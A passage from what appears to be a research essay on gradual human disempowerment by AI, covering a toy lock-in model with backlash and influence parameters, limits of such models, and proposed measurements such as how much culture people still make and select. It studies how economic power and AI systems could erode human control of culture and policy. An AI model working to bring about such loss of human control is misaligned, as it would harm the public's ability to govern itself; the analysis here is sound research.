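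J + (k − b)p₁/2 > T

With the numbers above, lock-in disappears once b reaches 1.5, when the backlash is three quarters as strong as the influence that comes from economic power. If b is greater than k, growing power reduces support for the companies.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of b, which historical examples don't settle. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Such cases show that new technology can provoke organised resistance, but not that the resistance is strong enough to change the outcome. AI could also give opponents better ways to organise, or make more people dependent on the companies they would oppose.

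Other parts of the critique are harder to put into a small module. Jedlička expects AI to spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ, so one set of parameters would not describe them all. Early decisions can also have lasting effects, as when an 1846 law settled Britain's railway gauge. People also respond to predictions, which no fixed value of b would capture. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, whereas a widely believed forecast of disempowerment might provoke enough opposition to prevent it.

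For these reasons, researchers can use such a module to check whether an argument for lock-in is consistent and what it requires, but not to estimate how likely lock-in is or when it would happen.

### What to measure first

It would be most useful to measure whether opinions return to where they were after a push ends, because this would help decide between the Ising rule and anchored averaging. The longer experiment on connected users suggested earlier for X's feed could test this if researchers also found a way to separate the effect of conformity from the effects of habits and the accounts users follow.

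The next unknown is k, the change in opinion that economic power can buy. Studies of broadcasters and chatbots measure the effect of exposure, but estimating k also requires knowing how much exposure a given amount of money buys. Owning a platform or deciding how an AI assistant answers may be a much cheaper way to reach people than advertising. Researchers could estimate the backlash b from the same studies if they also recorded whether people knew who was trying to influence them and how they reacted.

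Measuring p₁ means estimating how much public opinion changes laws and demand. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) offers a way to estimate such links from historical records. It fits equations to data on democracy, inequality and GDP per capita in 148 countries and territories since the end of the Cold War. The equations give the usual direction of change at each combination of these variables and the amount of randomness around it. Adding a measure of opinion could show whether changes in opinion tend to precede changes in policy. But most of those records come from a time when economies and states still depended on people, and the disempowerment argument is that this dependence could end.

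Researchers would also have to measure how much of culture people still make, choose and discuss with one another. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of widely consumed content that people create and how common close relationships with AI systems are. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo proposes an index with four parts:

- the share of popular works that people create
- the share of decisions about what to distribute that people make
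- how much people interact with one another and not with AI
- how varied AI-made and AI-selected culture is, compared with what people produce

The index is a weighted average, and each country sets its own weights. With equal weights, a country that scored 0.9 on three parts and 0.1 on distribution would get 0.7, the same as a country that scored 0.7 on everything. Yet in the first country, people would make nearly all the culture while AI systems decided which of it anyone saw. A model should therefore use the four parts separately, and researchers could compare countries only if they all measured each part in the same way.
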